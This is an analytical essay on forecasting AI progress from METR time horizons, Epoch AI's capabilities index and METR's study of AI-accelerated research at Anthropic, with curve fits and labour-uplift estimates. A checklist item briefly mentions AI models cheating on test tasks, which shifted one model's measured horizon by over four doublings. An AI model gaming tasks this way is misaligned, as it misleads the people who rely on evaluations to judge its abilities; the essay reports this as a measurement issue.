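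The same error would hardly affect the long-run trend. METR's record since 2019 covers about 13 doublings, so removing one would lengthen the average doubling time by less than a tenth. The evidence for long-run exponential growth can therefore be strong even if the evidence for a recent speed-up is weak. If the estimates are instead too low, the real speed-up is larger than it looks.

### People who fail, and people who are unusually fast

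METR leaves failed human attempts out of its task times, because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with how long the task takes. But if someone works for six hours without finishing, the task may well take more than six hours. Leaving these attempts out probably makes tasks look shorter than they are.

In November 2026, ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data with failed attempts included, and the horizons rose by between 28% and 47%. That is about half a doubling, or one to two months of progress at the recent pace. Including the failures changes the level of the curve much more than its slope. But if people fail more often on long tasks, leaving out their failures lowers the longest horizons most and hides some acceleration.

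Only a few people had attempted some of the tasks, and some of the task times were METR's estimates. Accounting for this uncertainty made the confidence intervals around the horizons 14% wider but barely changed the doubling time.

Another possible bias is that stronger people worked on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test without more data from METR. They would finish sooner, making the hard tasks look too short and the top of the curve too low. If skill rose steadily with task length, the true curve would be steeper than the measured one but no more bent. If the strongest people worked only on the longest tasks, the true curve would bend upward more than METR's.

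### Changing the tasks

Changing the tasks used to measure progress can change the shape of the curve even when the overall doubling time stays the same. In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks to its set, removed 15 and revised 53. The doubling time over the whole record didn't change, but for models since 2023 it fell from 165 days to 131, so measured recent progress was faster even though the models were the same.

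The effect is largest if we compare GPT-5 with the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released 21 months earlier, in November 2023.

| | GPT-4, November 2023 | GPT-5, August 2025 | Doublings between them | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 8.5 minutes | 138 minutes | 4.0 | 5.2 months |
| New tasks | 3.6 minutes | 214 minutes | 5.9 | 3.6 months |

METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and considers them an improvement overall. It also changed the software it uses to run the tests, but that had only a small effect.

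The full curve now combines results from two sets of tasks. METR didn't rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new set, so it joined those models' old horizons to the new ones for later models. If the new tasks are relatively harder for weak models and easier for strong ones, the curve will bend near the join even if AI improved at a constant rate.

The choice of new tasks could also favour AI. Like most people who make benchmarks, METR's researchers mainly write tasks that current models fail but that models might manage in a year or two. They try to make these equally fair to people and AI. But if the long tasks they choose happen to suit AI, horizons at the top of the curve will be too high and growth will seem to speed up.

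### Training on similar tasks

Any task that a computer can grade can also be used for training. AI companies may therefore train their models on work much like METR's tasks, even if they never see those tasks. METR says it would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies build for training to avoid overstating real-world performance, which is hard.

If companies put more effort into this kind of training, horizons on METR's tasks grow faster than AI's abilities in general. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures of AI progress, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies had targeted both subjects in training, and computers can easily check answers in both. Epoch AI found no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test in a format that recent training hadn't focused on. But Epoch AI had only about a year of results on that test from before reasoning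 models arrived, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

This kind of speed-up is real for the work that companies train on, which includes some programming at AI companies. But we can't assume that it applies equally to everything a programmer or researcher does. METR has found that horizons are about as long for mathematics as for software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an AI to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

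Several benchmarks that show acceleration together may be little better evidence than one if they share the same faults. A critic of METR's graph argued on the AI news site Transformer that other benchmarks do share its faults, since many of them also use guessed task times and the companies train heavily for all of them.

### METR's November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues addressed two of these faults in their November update. The longer tasks raised the limit of what METR could measure, and the open-ended ones covered work that a computer can't easily grade. METR still scored difficulty by human working time, according to Newsroom America, but the times for the longest new tasks are estimates, so a systematic error in them could distort the end of the curve.

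The update doesn't suggest that the doubling time is still shrinking. Faisal reports 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is longer than the 89 days METR found in January for models since 2024. If the doubling time had kept shrinking during 2026, it should have been less than 89 days. The comparison is only suggestive because METR changed the tasks in between. Still, it fits a trend that sped up around 2024 and then stayed roughly exponential better than one that is still accelerating.

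AI did worse on the tasks that require judgement. Models designed AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also rated philosophical arguments less well than people did. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to work that depends on judgement. For example, a company may need months to find out whether it chose a good research direction.

Models have improved at designing evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR rated the best models "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, while newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". Faisal, however, writes that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work.

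Grades like these rank models but don't measure the distance between them. Going from "clearly below" to "borderline above" could be a large step or a small one, so two such grades can't show whether progress is exponential, let alone whether it is accelerating. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects it to remain difficult to establish trends for work that is hard to check. At present, forecasters can measure a doubling time only for the kind of work that companies can most easily train AI to do.

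### Checks for a chart that bends

- Identify the unit on the vertical axis, then redraw the chart using its logarithm or its inverse. If the bend disappears, work out which unit the forecast depends on.
- Find out whether every model attempted the same tasks. If not, compare the growth rates using only models that attempted both sets.
- Count the tasks near the top of the range, and check how many of them people actually completed while someone timed them.
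- Remove every model above the test's stated limit and see whether the rest of the curve still bends.
- Ask how the testers counted attempts in which the AI cheated. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this choice changed the horizon by more than four doublings.
- Plot the models' ability scores next to their horizons. If ability rises in a straight line while the horizon bends upward, longer tasks are getting easier to reach but AI is not improving faster.
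- Look for the same bend in work that a computer can't grade.

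## Fitting the rival curves and comparing them

A forecaster who trusts the measure can compare growth curves by fitting each to past data and checking how well it predicts the results of models released later. This is a better test than how closely each curve fits the past data, because a curve that is free to bend nearly always fits at least as closely as a straight line.

### Preparing the data and writing down the curves

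The first step is to keep only the models that beat every earlier model when they came out. Companies also release many small, cheap models, and including them would obscure the trend among the most capable ones. This removes most of the data. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, and only 17 of them set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

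The next step is to convert each time horizon h to y = log₂ h, so that each doubling adds 1 to y. An error of a factor of two then counts as much for a one-minute horizon as for a ten-hour one. The index needs no logarithm, because a straight line on it can already represent a constant doubling time.

The table gives the four main candidates, with t as the release date.

| Curve | Formula | Parameters to estimate |
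|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential growth) | y = a + bt | 2 |
| Line with one break (single speed-up) | y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − s) | 4 |
| Hyperbola | y = a − p × log₂(T − t) | 3 |
| S-curve | y = log₂ C − log₂(1 + e^(−k(t − m))) | 3 |

On the straight line, the doubling time is 1/b. In the second formula, the doubling time changes from 1/b to 1/(b + c) at the break date s. The hyperbola reaches infinity at date T, and each doubling takes 2^(−1/p) times as long as the one before, so with p = 6.6 each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The S-curve looks exponential at first, reaches half its ceiling C at date m, and then levels off.

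Other curves bend upward without reaching infinity. In its April 2026 comparison, Epoch AI fitted eight curves, including a quadratic, y = a + bt + ct², and a curve on which y itself grows exponentially.

### Why extra parameters need a penalty

A straight line is a line with one break where c is zero, so the line with a break can never fit worse than the straight line, even if the pace never changed. A curve with enough parameters can pass through every point, but it then fits both the trend and the measurement errors.

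Two common scores correct for this:

AIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + 2k

BIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + k × ln n

Here n is the number of models, k is the number of parameters, and RSS is the sum of the squared distances between the points and the curve. Lower scores are better. BIC has the larger penalty with eight or more models.

For the 17 records on its index, Epoch AI calculated an AIC of 48.8 and a BIC of 50.4 for a single straight line, and 43.6 and 47.0 for a line with a break. These scores imply that the break cut the squared error by about 42%, which lowers both scores by about 9. The two extra parameters add back 4 points of AIC and nearly 6 of BIC, so the line with a break still has the lower, better score on both. R², the usual measure of fit, rises only from about 0.94 to 0.965, so a high R² for a straight line is weak evidence that the pace never changed.

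How much this should persuade someone depends on what they believed before. A reader of the blog post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* suggested setting odds first, such as four to one in favour of a single line, and then updating them. Epoch AI's BIC scores favour the break by a factor of 5.7, so someone who started at those odds would end up thinking a break about 59% likely.

### Testing the curves on later models

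Forecasters can also test directly how well each curve predicts later records. They fit each curve to the earliest few records, predict the later ones and note the errors. Then they add one more record and repeat.

Epoch AI ran this test with at least four or five starting points per curve, and decided beforehand to compare errors over the six months after each cut-off. Two separate lines best described the data on time horizons, the capabilities index and a mathematics index. One line was for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and the other was for all other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

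Several upward-bending curves also did well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a precise growth rate. Its broad conclusions held when it used only the main numbered releases from three companies, and when it filled in a value for every day so that frequent releases wouldn't look like fast progress.

The pair of lines had an unfair advantage, however, because Epoch AI chose where to divide them after seeing what happened. Someone fitting curves in January 2024 couldn't have known that reasoning models would need a separate line.

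### METR's comparison and what it left open

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues compared three curves for 11 leading models since 2019. The exponential had an R² of at least 0.96, while a linear increase in hours and a hyperbola both fitted poorly.

A simple hyperbola, where p is 1, fails because it would have made the horizon infinite about a day and a half after Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. On this curve, the horizon is inversely proportional to the time left before date T. Horizons grew about 1,500-fold in the six years between GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the time left would have had to shrink to about 1/1,500 of its starting value.

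A hyperbola can come arbitrarily close to an exponential if p is large enough and T is late enough. The poor fit is therefore evidence against a simple hyperbola, but not against growth that is only slightly faster than exponential. Kwa and colleagues did not try curves with more parameters because they expected overfitting, given 11 models and such a good exponential fit.

A later analysis tried several of those curves. For *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a blogger estimated task difficulty and model ability together, using METR's results up to GPT-5.2. A straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve described the data about equally well. Their forecasts were very different:

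| Curve for ability over time | Average date for a 125-year horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| S-curve | Almost never | |

The blogger also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The analysis started with a range of plausible dates, and METR's data barely changed it. A date estimated from a fit like this therefore mostly reflects the starting assumption.

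Which curve fits better can also depend on how one defines the horizon. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues, partly from AIC scores, that a horizon measured against human success rates probably grows hyperbolically. The post accepts that METR's horizon, which uses a fixed success rate, is probably growing exponentially.

### The case for an S-curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that an S-curve, which levels off, fits METR's data just as well. They used 15 leading models up to November 2025. Their curve reached its midpoint on 6 June 2025, which would mean growth had already begun to slow.

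The curve fitted very closely, with an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues measured the error in minutes rather than doublings, so the score depends almost entirely on the newest models. Missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 162 minutes by 10% gives a squared error of about 260, while missing GPT-2's two seconds by a factor of ten gives almost none. METR had fitted its exponential to logarithms, so it was bound to do worse on this score. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them.

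Newer models provide a better test. An S-curve's ceiling is twice its height at the midpoint. METR estimated horizons of 91 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 110 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. Doubling these values puts the ceiling at a little over three hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Even the low end of METR's range, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling, so the curve failed soon after it was published.

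Ge and colleagues also built a model in which the basic system's skills and its reasoning each follow an S-curve, and the two are multiplied together. It stays close to METR's long-run exponential until July 2026 and then flattens. Measured horizons were already above both curves by May, when they reached 16 hours. Greenblatt had expected METR's trend to reach that level only at the end of the year.

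The idea behind that model is still reasonable. Each new technique may improve quickly and then level off, and the overall trend looks exponential only if another technique arrives in time. A long exponential trend in the past doesn't guarantee that new techniques will keep arriving in time.

Kwa and colleagues had already written that it is essentially impossible to predict when, or whether, growth will level off. METR gives the same reason for not fitting S-curves now, since with data from only the early part of the curve, tiny differences lead to wildly different ceilings. Ge and colleagues misstate this position when they attribute to METR the claim that an S-curve fitted to the data would start to flatten only in the distant future.

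The formula shows why. If E is the horizon on the exponential that an S-curve follows at first, the S-curve's own horizon is

h = E / (1 + E/C)

When the exponential reaches a tenth of the ceiling, the S-curve is only 9% below it. The S-curve falls a factor of two below the exponential only when the exponential reaches the ceiling. If measurements can be wrong by a factor of two, forecasters can't detect the ceiling until growth has nearly reached it.

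### The break around 2024

METR's time horizons began growing faster sometime between 2023 and 2025. The table shows the doubling times METR calculated in January 2026, followed by the figure Faisal reported in November.

| Models included | Doubling time | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 162 to 223 days |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 107 to 161 days |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | Not given |
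| Recent models, November 2026 | About 110 days | Not given |

The range for 2019 to 2025 comes from METR's old tasks. On those tasks, the range for models since 2023 was 129 to 211 days. That overlaps heavily with the range for the whole period, so the speed-up was much less clear.

The 196-day figure also includes the fast recent years, so it understates the change. From GPT-2 in February 2019 to the November 2023 version of GPT-4, horizons doubled about every seven months based on GPT-4's score on the old tasks, or about every nine months based on its score on the new ones.

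Analysts agree more about whether the trend broke than about when. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* reports that a line with a break scored better on BIC than a single line, with the faster trend starting around February or March 2024. When the blogger repeatedly removed a random fifth of the models, the typical break date was late April 2024, but in 5% of the runs it was January 2023 or earlier.

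On the capabilities index, Epoch AI found that the best-fitting break was on 8 April 2024, when progress sped up from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, a factor of 1.85. When the researchers resampled the models, the break beat a single line 90% of the time on AIC and about 80% on BIC. The 90% range for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the range for the date was March 2023 to August 2024. In METR's time horizons, Epoch AI found a smaller speed-up of 40%, in October 2024.

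Part of the change may have been a sudden jump. Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line, rising 14 points a year, to record-setting reasoning models and another, rising 6 points a year, to earlier kinds of model. In mid-September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, the two lines were almost 5 points apart, or about nine months of progress at the old pace. A smooth curve drawn through a jump like this will bend upward even if growth was steady before and after it.

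### One break or steady bending?

Epoch AI's search for a break can't answer this question, because it compared only a one-line fit with a two-line fit. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* notes that real accelerations might be more gradual and need other methods to detect.

The next table roughly compares METR's published horizons with three simple curves. In the first, the horizon has doubled every 3.9 months since November 2023. In the second, each doubling since then has taken 10% less time than the one before. The third starts with GPT-2 in 2019, and each doubling takes 5% less time than the one before. All three match METR's figure of about 40 hours in November 2026.

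| Model | METR's estimate | Constant doubling since 2023 | 10% shorter each time since 2023 | 5% shorter each time since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 60 minutes | 59 minutes | 28 minutes | 84 minutes |
| o3, April 2025 | 121 minutes | 79 minutes | 37 minutes | 107 minutes |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 214 minutes | 153 minutes | 69 minutes | 185 minutes |
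| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 320 minutes | 290 minutes | 135 minutes | 321 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 hours | 7.4 hours | 3.7 hours | 7.8 hours |
| Best model, November 2026 | 40 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours |

A curve with a constant doubling time since late 2023 stays within 0.7 doublings of every measured horizon. The curve whose doubling time shrinks by 10% is 1.1 to 1.7 doublings too low for every model between its endpoints. It has to start slowly and finish fast to reach 40 hours on time, but measured horizons grew quickly from the start. This is evidence against a doubling time that has shrunk sharply and steadily since 2023, though METR changed its tasks before the last measurement.

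The gentle curve is harder to rule out because it is about as accurate as constant doubling from 2025 onward. It misses GPT-4 by 1.6 doublings, but GPT-4's horizon on the old tasks was 8.5 minutes, close to the curve's value of 11 minutes. Time horizons alone therefore can't distinguish a single break in the trend around 2024 from a gentle bend that began years earlier.

The capabilities index is evidence for a break in the trend rather than a gradual curve. A gradual curve should keep getting steeper, but the 13 reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026 all lie within about 2 points of a straight line.

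Even here, the choice of end date can make growth appear to accelerate. A line through the first seven of those records rises by 12.7 points a year, and a line through the last seven rises by 18.3. But a chart of records always ends on a new record, which can make the latest growth look too fast. Claude Fable 5 set the last record on 9 June, and no model in the data had beaten it by 1 September. Counting those months, the best score had risen by only 13.5 points a year since October 2025.

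Todd had the same difficulty when he asked whether a second acceleration had begun in early 2026. His evidence from long agentic tasks was a single data point, which an unusually large increase in training compute could explain.

A break followed by steady growth is the better description so far, mainly because of the index. Choosing between that and a gently bending curve makes only a modest difference to forecasts of automated programming. On the gentle curve, the next doubling takes 3.7 months and later ones take less. Going from 40-hour to year-long tasks would take about 19 months on that curve, compared with 21 if every doubling took 3.7 months. Going from 40-hour to 125-year tasks would take about 35 months, compared with 47.

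### How long it takes to tell the curves apart

Suppose two forecasters agree on the current doubling time, but one expects it to stay constant and the other expects each doubling to take k times as long as the one before. After m of the current doubling times, the constant trend has doubled m times. The bending curve has doubled

n = ln(1 − (1 − k)m) / ln k

times. The difference, n − m, is the bending curve's lead. The table gives this lead in doublings, and the last column assumes that the current doubling time is 3.6 months.

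| Each doubling is shorter by | Lead after 3 doubling times | After 4 | After 5 | Months until the lead is one doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 22 |
| 10% | 0.4 | 0.85 | 1.6 | 15 |
| 20% | 1.1 | 3.2 | Infinite | 10 |

METR (2026) says that its estimates have usually been uncertain by about a factor of two, or one doubling, in each direction, and by more for recent models. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the super-exponential curve's lead over the exponential one exceeds a factor-of-two error after four to five doubling times, or 14 to 18 months.

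More precise measurements would help only a little, because the curves hardly separate at first. Halving the error to half a doubling would make them distinguishable after about 12 months instead of 15. Errors partly cancel when METR compares models on the same tasks, and testing several models in each period averages out some of the remaining error.

Uncertainty about the starting pace means it takes longer to tell the curves apart. If the doubling time could be a constant 3 months, instead of starting at 3.6 months and shrinking, both assumptions give about 4.7 doublings after 14 months. The curve with the shrinking doubling time doesn't get a full doubling ahead of the constant trend until about 20 months have passed.

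Someone who starts comparing the curves in November 2026 would therefore have to wait until at least early 2028 to tell them apart. By then, even with a constant doubling time, the horizon would have grown from 40 hours to between four and eight working months. If that is enough to automate programming, AI will have reached the milestone before anyone can tell from time horizons which curve it followed.

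The capabilities index could show a large change of pace earlier. Epoch AI expects that, if the trend since 2024 continues, a model that sets a record on 1 January 2027 will score about 170 (90% range: 166 to 176). A score above that range would suggest another speed-up. A bend of 10% per doubling would be too small to detect by then, since one doubling of the horizon currently corresponds to about 4 points.

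Even a clear bend in the data would not justify extending a hyperbola to the date when it reaches infinity. On the path Ord describes, research cycles can't keep getting shorter. Once the growth rate climbed more slowly, a hyperbola would start to overshoot, even though growth was still super-exponential.

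## Finding what caused a measured speed-up

Time horizons may not distinguish exponential from super-exponential growth before 2028. Forecasters who want an answer sooner can look for the cause of a speed-up that has already happened. If extra computing power or a new training method caused it, progress may settle at a new constant pace. If AI labour caused it, further acceleration is more likely, though not certain, because the better AI it produces can speed up progress again.

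### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's staff spent eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

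The data covered models that Anthropic hadn't released and included the date when most employees could start using a model. Public releases alone wouldn't show that a new model may already be helping to build its successor. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from records and interviews and didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests and remove any non-public information before publication. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. The removed material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Publishing it might not have settled the argument, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and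 researchers at both organisations were unsure what it showed overall.

Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future for criticising the redactions.

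### The evidence for a doubled pace

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, whose results people can grade clearly.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Scores have recently risen about 29 points a year, so they were rising about 15 points a year before.

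That interval allows only for errors in the models' scores. When METR varied its assumption about how difficulty is spread across the benchmark tasks, the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. At 1.1 there would be almost no speed-up to explain. A reader who has only the public chart should therefore be less confident than METR, which also relied on the evidence that Anthropic removed.

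When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for the gap: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, they made the speed-up look larger than it was.

Anthropic may also have progressed quickly because it was catching up. Todd noted that the company had been lagging on Epoch AI's index before 2026. A company that starts behind can copy methods that others have already found, but this source of fast progress runs out when the company reaches the front. The record score on the index rose in a nearly straight line from September 2024 to June 2026, which fits this explanation. But Epoch AI can score only models it has access to, and unreleased models are an important part of METR's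 case.

A separate estimate from inside Anthropic supports the same conclusion as AECI. In August the company's public report said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

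### Other ways to read the chart

Anthropic's public models, taken alone, could be explained more simply if Claude Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and the pace otherwise never changed. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it reported that the model was about 1 point above the old trend, within the margin of error, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. At the old pace, which Anthropic calculated as 13.6 points a year, 5.8 points is about five months of progress.

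A bigger model could explain such a jump. Todd pointed out that Mythos costs about five times as much to use, which suggests that it is about five times as large. If Anthropic made one unusually large increase in training compute, it brought future progress forward and can't make such an increase every few months.

The unreleased models' scores are evidence against a one-time jump as the whole explanation. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this explanation was defensible until METR added those models to the chart. The models kept scoring above the level that the old slope would have reached after the jump. METR also thought that these models made a lasting change more plausible.

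A speed-up can include both a jump and a lasting change. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum user redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump with Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, matched the data quite well. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to benefit from it, raised the factor to 1.69.

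The next table shows what each reading predicts, using an old pace of about 15 points a year.

| Reading of the chart | Current pace compared with the old one | AECI points gained over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| One-time jump with Mythos, then the old pace | 1 | 15 |
| Jump with Mythos, then a steeper slope | 1.63 | 25 |
| Jump with Mythos, then a steeper slope after ten weeks | 1.69 | 26 |
| Steeper slope since October 2025, with no jump | 1.9 | 29 |

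A year of new scores should therefore show whether the jump alone explains the speed-up. Distinguishing 25 points from 29 would be much harder, and all four interpretations assume that the pace is now constant.

The choice of models also affects the slope. dprkay found that Anthropic's models outside the Mythos family had recently improved by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos family. The two trends can't both last, because the smaller, non-Mythos models would soon overtake the larger Mythos ones. The smaller models may be catching up because Anthropic can train them on Mythos's output, which would make part of their recent progress temporary.

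METR says it is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. This rules out the most obvious cause of a steeper slope, but may not rule out a jump. For example, if Anthropic's earlier models used less compute than the trend allowed, a single large model could return to the trend and still look like a jump.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. By that estimate, if the pace of progress doubled, AI alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast as before. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic removed some of the evidence behind it.

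Anthropic's researchers disagreed about what caused the speed-up. One told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third preferred an explanation unrelated to AI, but Anthropic removed the words that identified it.

Computing power could still explain part of the speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that extra computing power for experiments is a likely driver. METR's statement is about the compute used to train models, and a company can run many more experiments without making its main training runs grow faster. Researchers would then find better algorithms sooner even without help from AI, and progress would slow once computing power for experiments grew more slowly.

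For now, AI mostly helps people do research. It can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it could soon. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, stresses that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic removed the details of METR's bottleneck analysis, so outsiders can't check which bottlenecks METR considered.

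### From the pace of progress to research labour

If AI did double the pace, it must be making researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra roughly estimated how much more, without having seen the redacted evidence.

She estimates labour uplift, which is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to achieve what they now achieve with it. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an uplift of 4 means that Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI help and having all its technical staff do four hours of work every hour without it. The extra speed would apply to everything they do, including meetings and thinking, so it would be worth far more than hiring four times as many people.

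Cotra's first step separates algorithms from hardware. A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so their growth rates add. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to supply all the extra progress:

a = 1 + (p − 1) / s

Here p is the overall pace compared with the old one, s is the share of past progress that came from algorithms, and a is how many times faster algorithms must now improve. If the overall pace doubles, a is 3 if algorithms supplied half of past progress and 2.5 if they supplied two-thirds. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

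Her second step separates labour from experiments. Like Davidson and Houlden, she assumes that labour and computing power matter equally. Algorithmic progress then rises with the square root of labour uplift, so

L = a²

and an a of 2 to 3 requires a labour uplift L of 4 to 9.

The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift that was enough to double the pace at first won't keep it doubled. Cotra estimates that the uplift needed by now is about 10, though she says it could be substantially higher or lower.

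An example with invented numbers shows why the uplift must keep growing. Suppose total research effort had to double every year to keep algorithms improving steadily at the old pace, and hiring and new computers supplied that doubling. If algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, effort must double 2.5 times a year. Hiring and computers still supply one doubling, so AI must supply the other 1.5. Because effort rises only with the square root of labour, the uplift must double three times a year. It would start at 6.3, pass 10 after three months and reach about 18 after six.

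So labour uplift can grow exponentially, and very fast, while capability improves at a constant pace. If the uplift stopped growing at 6.3, progress would gradually slow toward its old rate.

### What happens if an assumption fails

The table gives the initial uplift, before the third step. The first row assumes that algorithms accounted for half of past progress, that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and that AI caused the whole speed-up. Each later row changes one assumption.

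| Case | Overall pace AI must explain | How much faster algorithms improve | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Algorithms supplied two-thirds of past progress | 2 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| AI caused 80% of the speed-up | 1.8 | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| Mythos was a jump, and the slope is 1.63 times as steep | 1.63 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| The true factor is at the low end of METR's range | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
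| The true factor is at the high end of METR's range | 3 | 5 | 25 |
| Experiments have twice the computing power that the old trend would have given them | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Labour has a weight of 70% in research | 2 | 3 | 4.8 |
| Labour has a weight of 30% in research | 2 | 3 | 39 |

The weight of labour matters most, and nobody has measured it well. The formula also assumes that enough labour can always make up for a shortage of computing power. If it can't, perhaps no uplift could make algorithms improve three times as fast, in which case something other than AI labour must have caused much of the speed-up.

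Errors in the first column matter nearly as much, because the second step squares them. Someone who thinks the true overall factor is 1.3 only needs to believe that AI makes researchers about 2.6 times as fast.

### Staff reports and Greenblatt's estimate

In October, Anthropic's staff reported that the company's most capable internal model made them, on average, about 12 times as fast at their own work, which is close to Cotra's uplift of 10. The figure comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

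The poll's match with Cotra's estimate is weaker support than it looks, because her method could have produced almost any number from 3 to 39 under reasonable assumptions, and many poll results would have agreed with it. Respondents may also leave out time spent waiting for a training run, or quick experiments that they learn nothing from.

The amount of code that Anthropic's contributors merge gives a lower figure. METR calculated an uplift above 2 from the eightfold rise in merged code, though some of its own researchers disagree, and Anthropic says the rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In Cotra's formulas, an uplift of exactly 2 makes algorithms improve 1.4 times as fast and overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. The code count is therefore compatible with a doubled pace but is far from enough to establish one.

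Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, estimates that making engineers ten times as fast would speed up AI progress by only about 70%. Cotra estimates that a roughly tenfold uplift would double the pace of progress, but her uplift also covers the people who choose and interpret experiments. In her formulas, a 70% gain corresponds to a labour uplift of about 5.8. The two estimates agree if making engineers ten times as fast speeds up progress about as much as making all research labour six times as fast.

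METR and Greenblatt disagree more about how quickly AI's help could have grown. In *My picture of the present in AI*, published just before Anthropic announced Mythos, Greenblatt estimated that AI made engineers 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 times as fast by the spring. He also thought it very unlikely that Mythos was giving Anthropic's staff a fourfold uplift. By his conversion, a 70% gain in October would require AI to make engineers ten times as fast, up from 1.6 times about half a year earlier. Either AI became much more useful during those months, or it began to help with much more than engineering, or it caused less of the speed-up than METR guessed.

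### A puzzle about timing

AI helped much less in late 2025 than it does now. If the labour uplift was 1.4 at the start of 2026, Cotra's formulas imply that overall progress was only about 9% faster. AI therefore can't have caused most of a speed-up that began in October 2025, and METR agrees that other factors probably played a large part at that time.

This is hard to reconcile with a single straight line that has been 1.9 times as steep since October 2025. If AI's contribution grew from almost nothing to most of the speed-up while the total stayed the same, the other causes must have shrunk about as fast as AI's contribution grew. That could have happened if, for instance, Anthropic finished catching up with its rivals in the spring. The simpler possibility is that the pace rose during the year, which a single straight line would not show.

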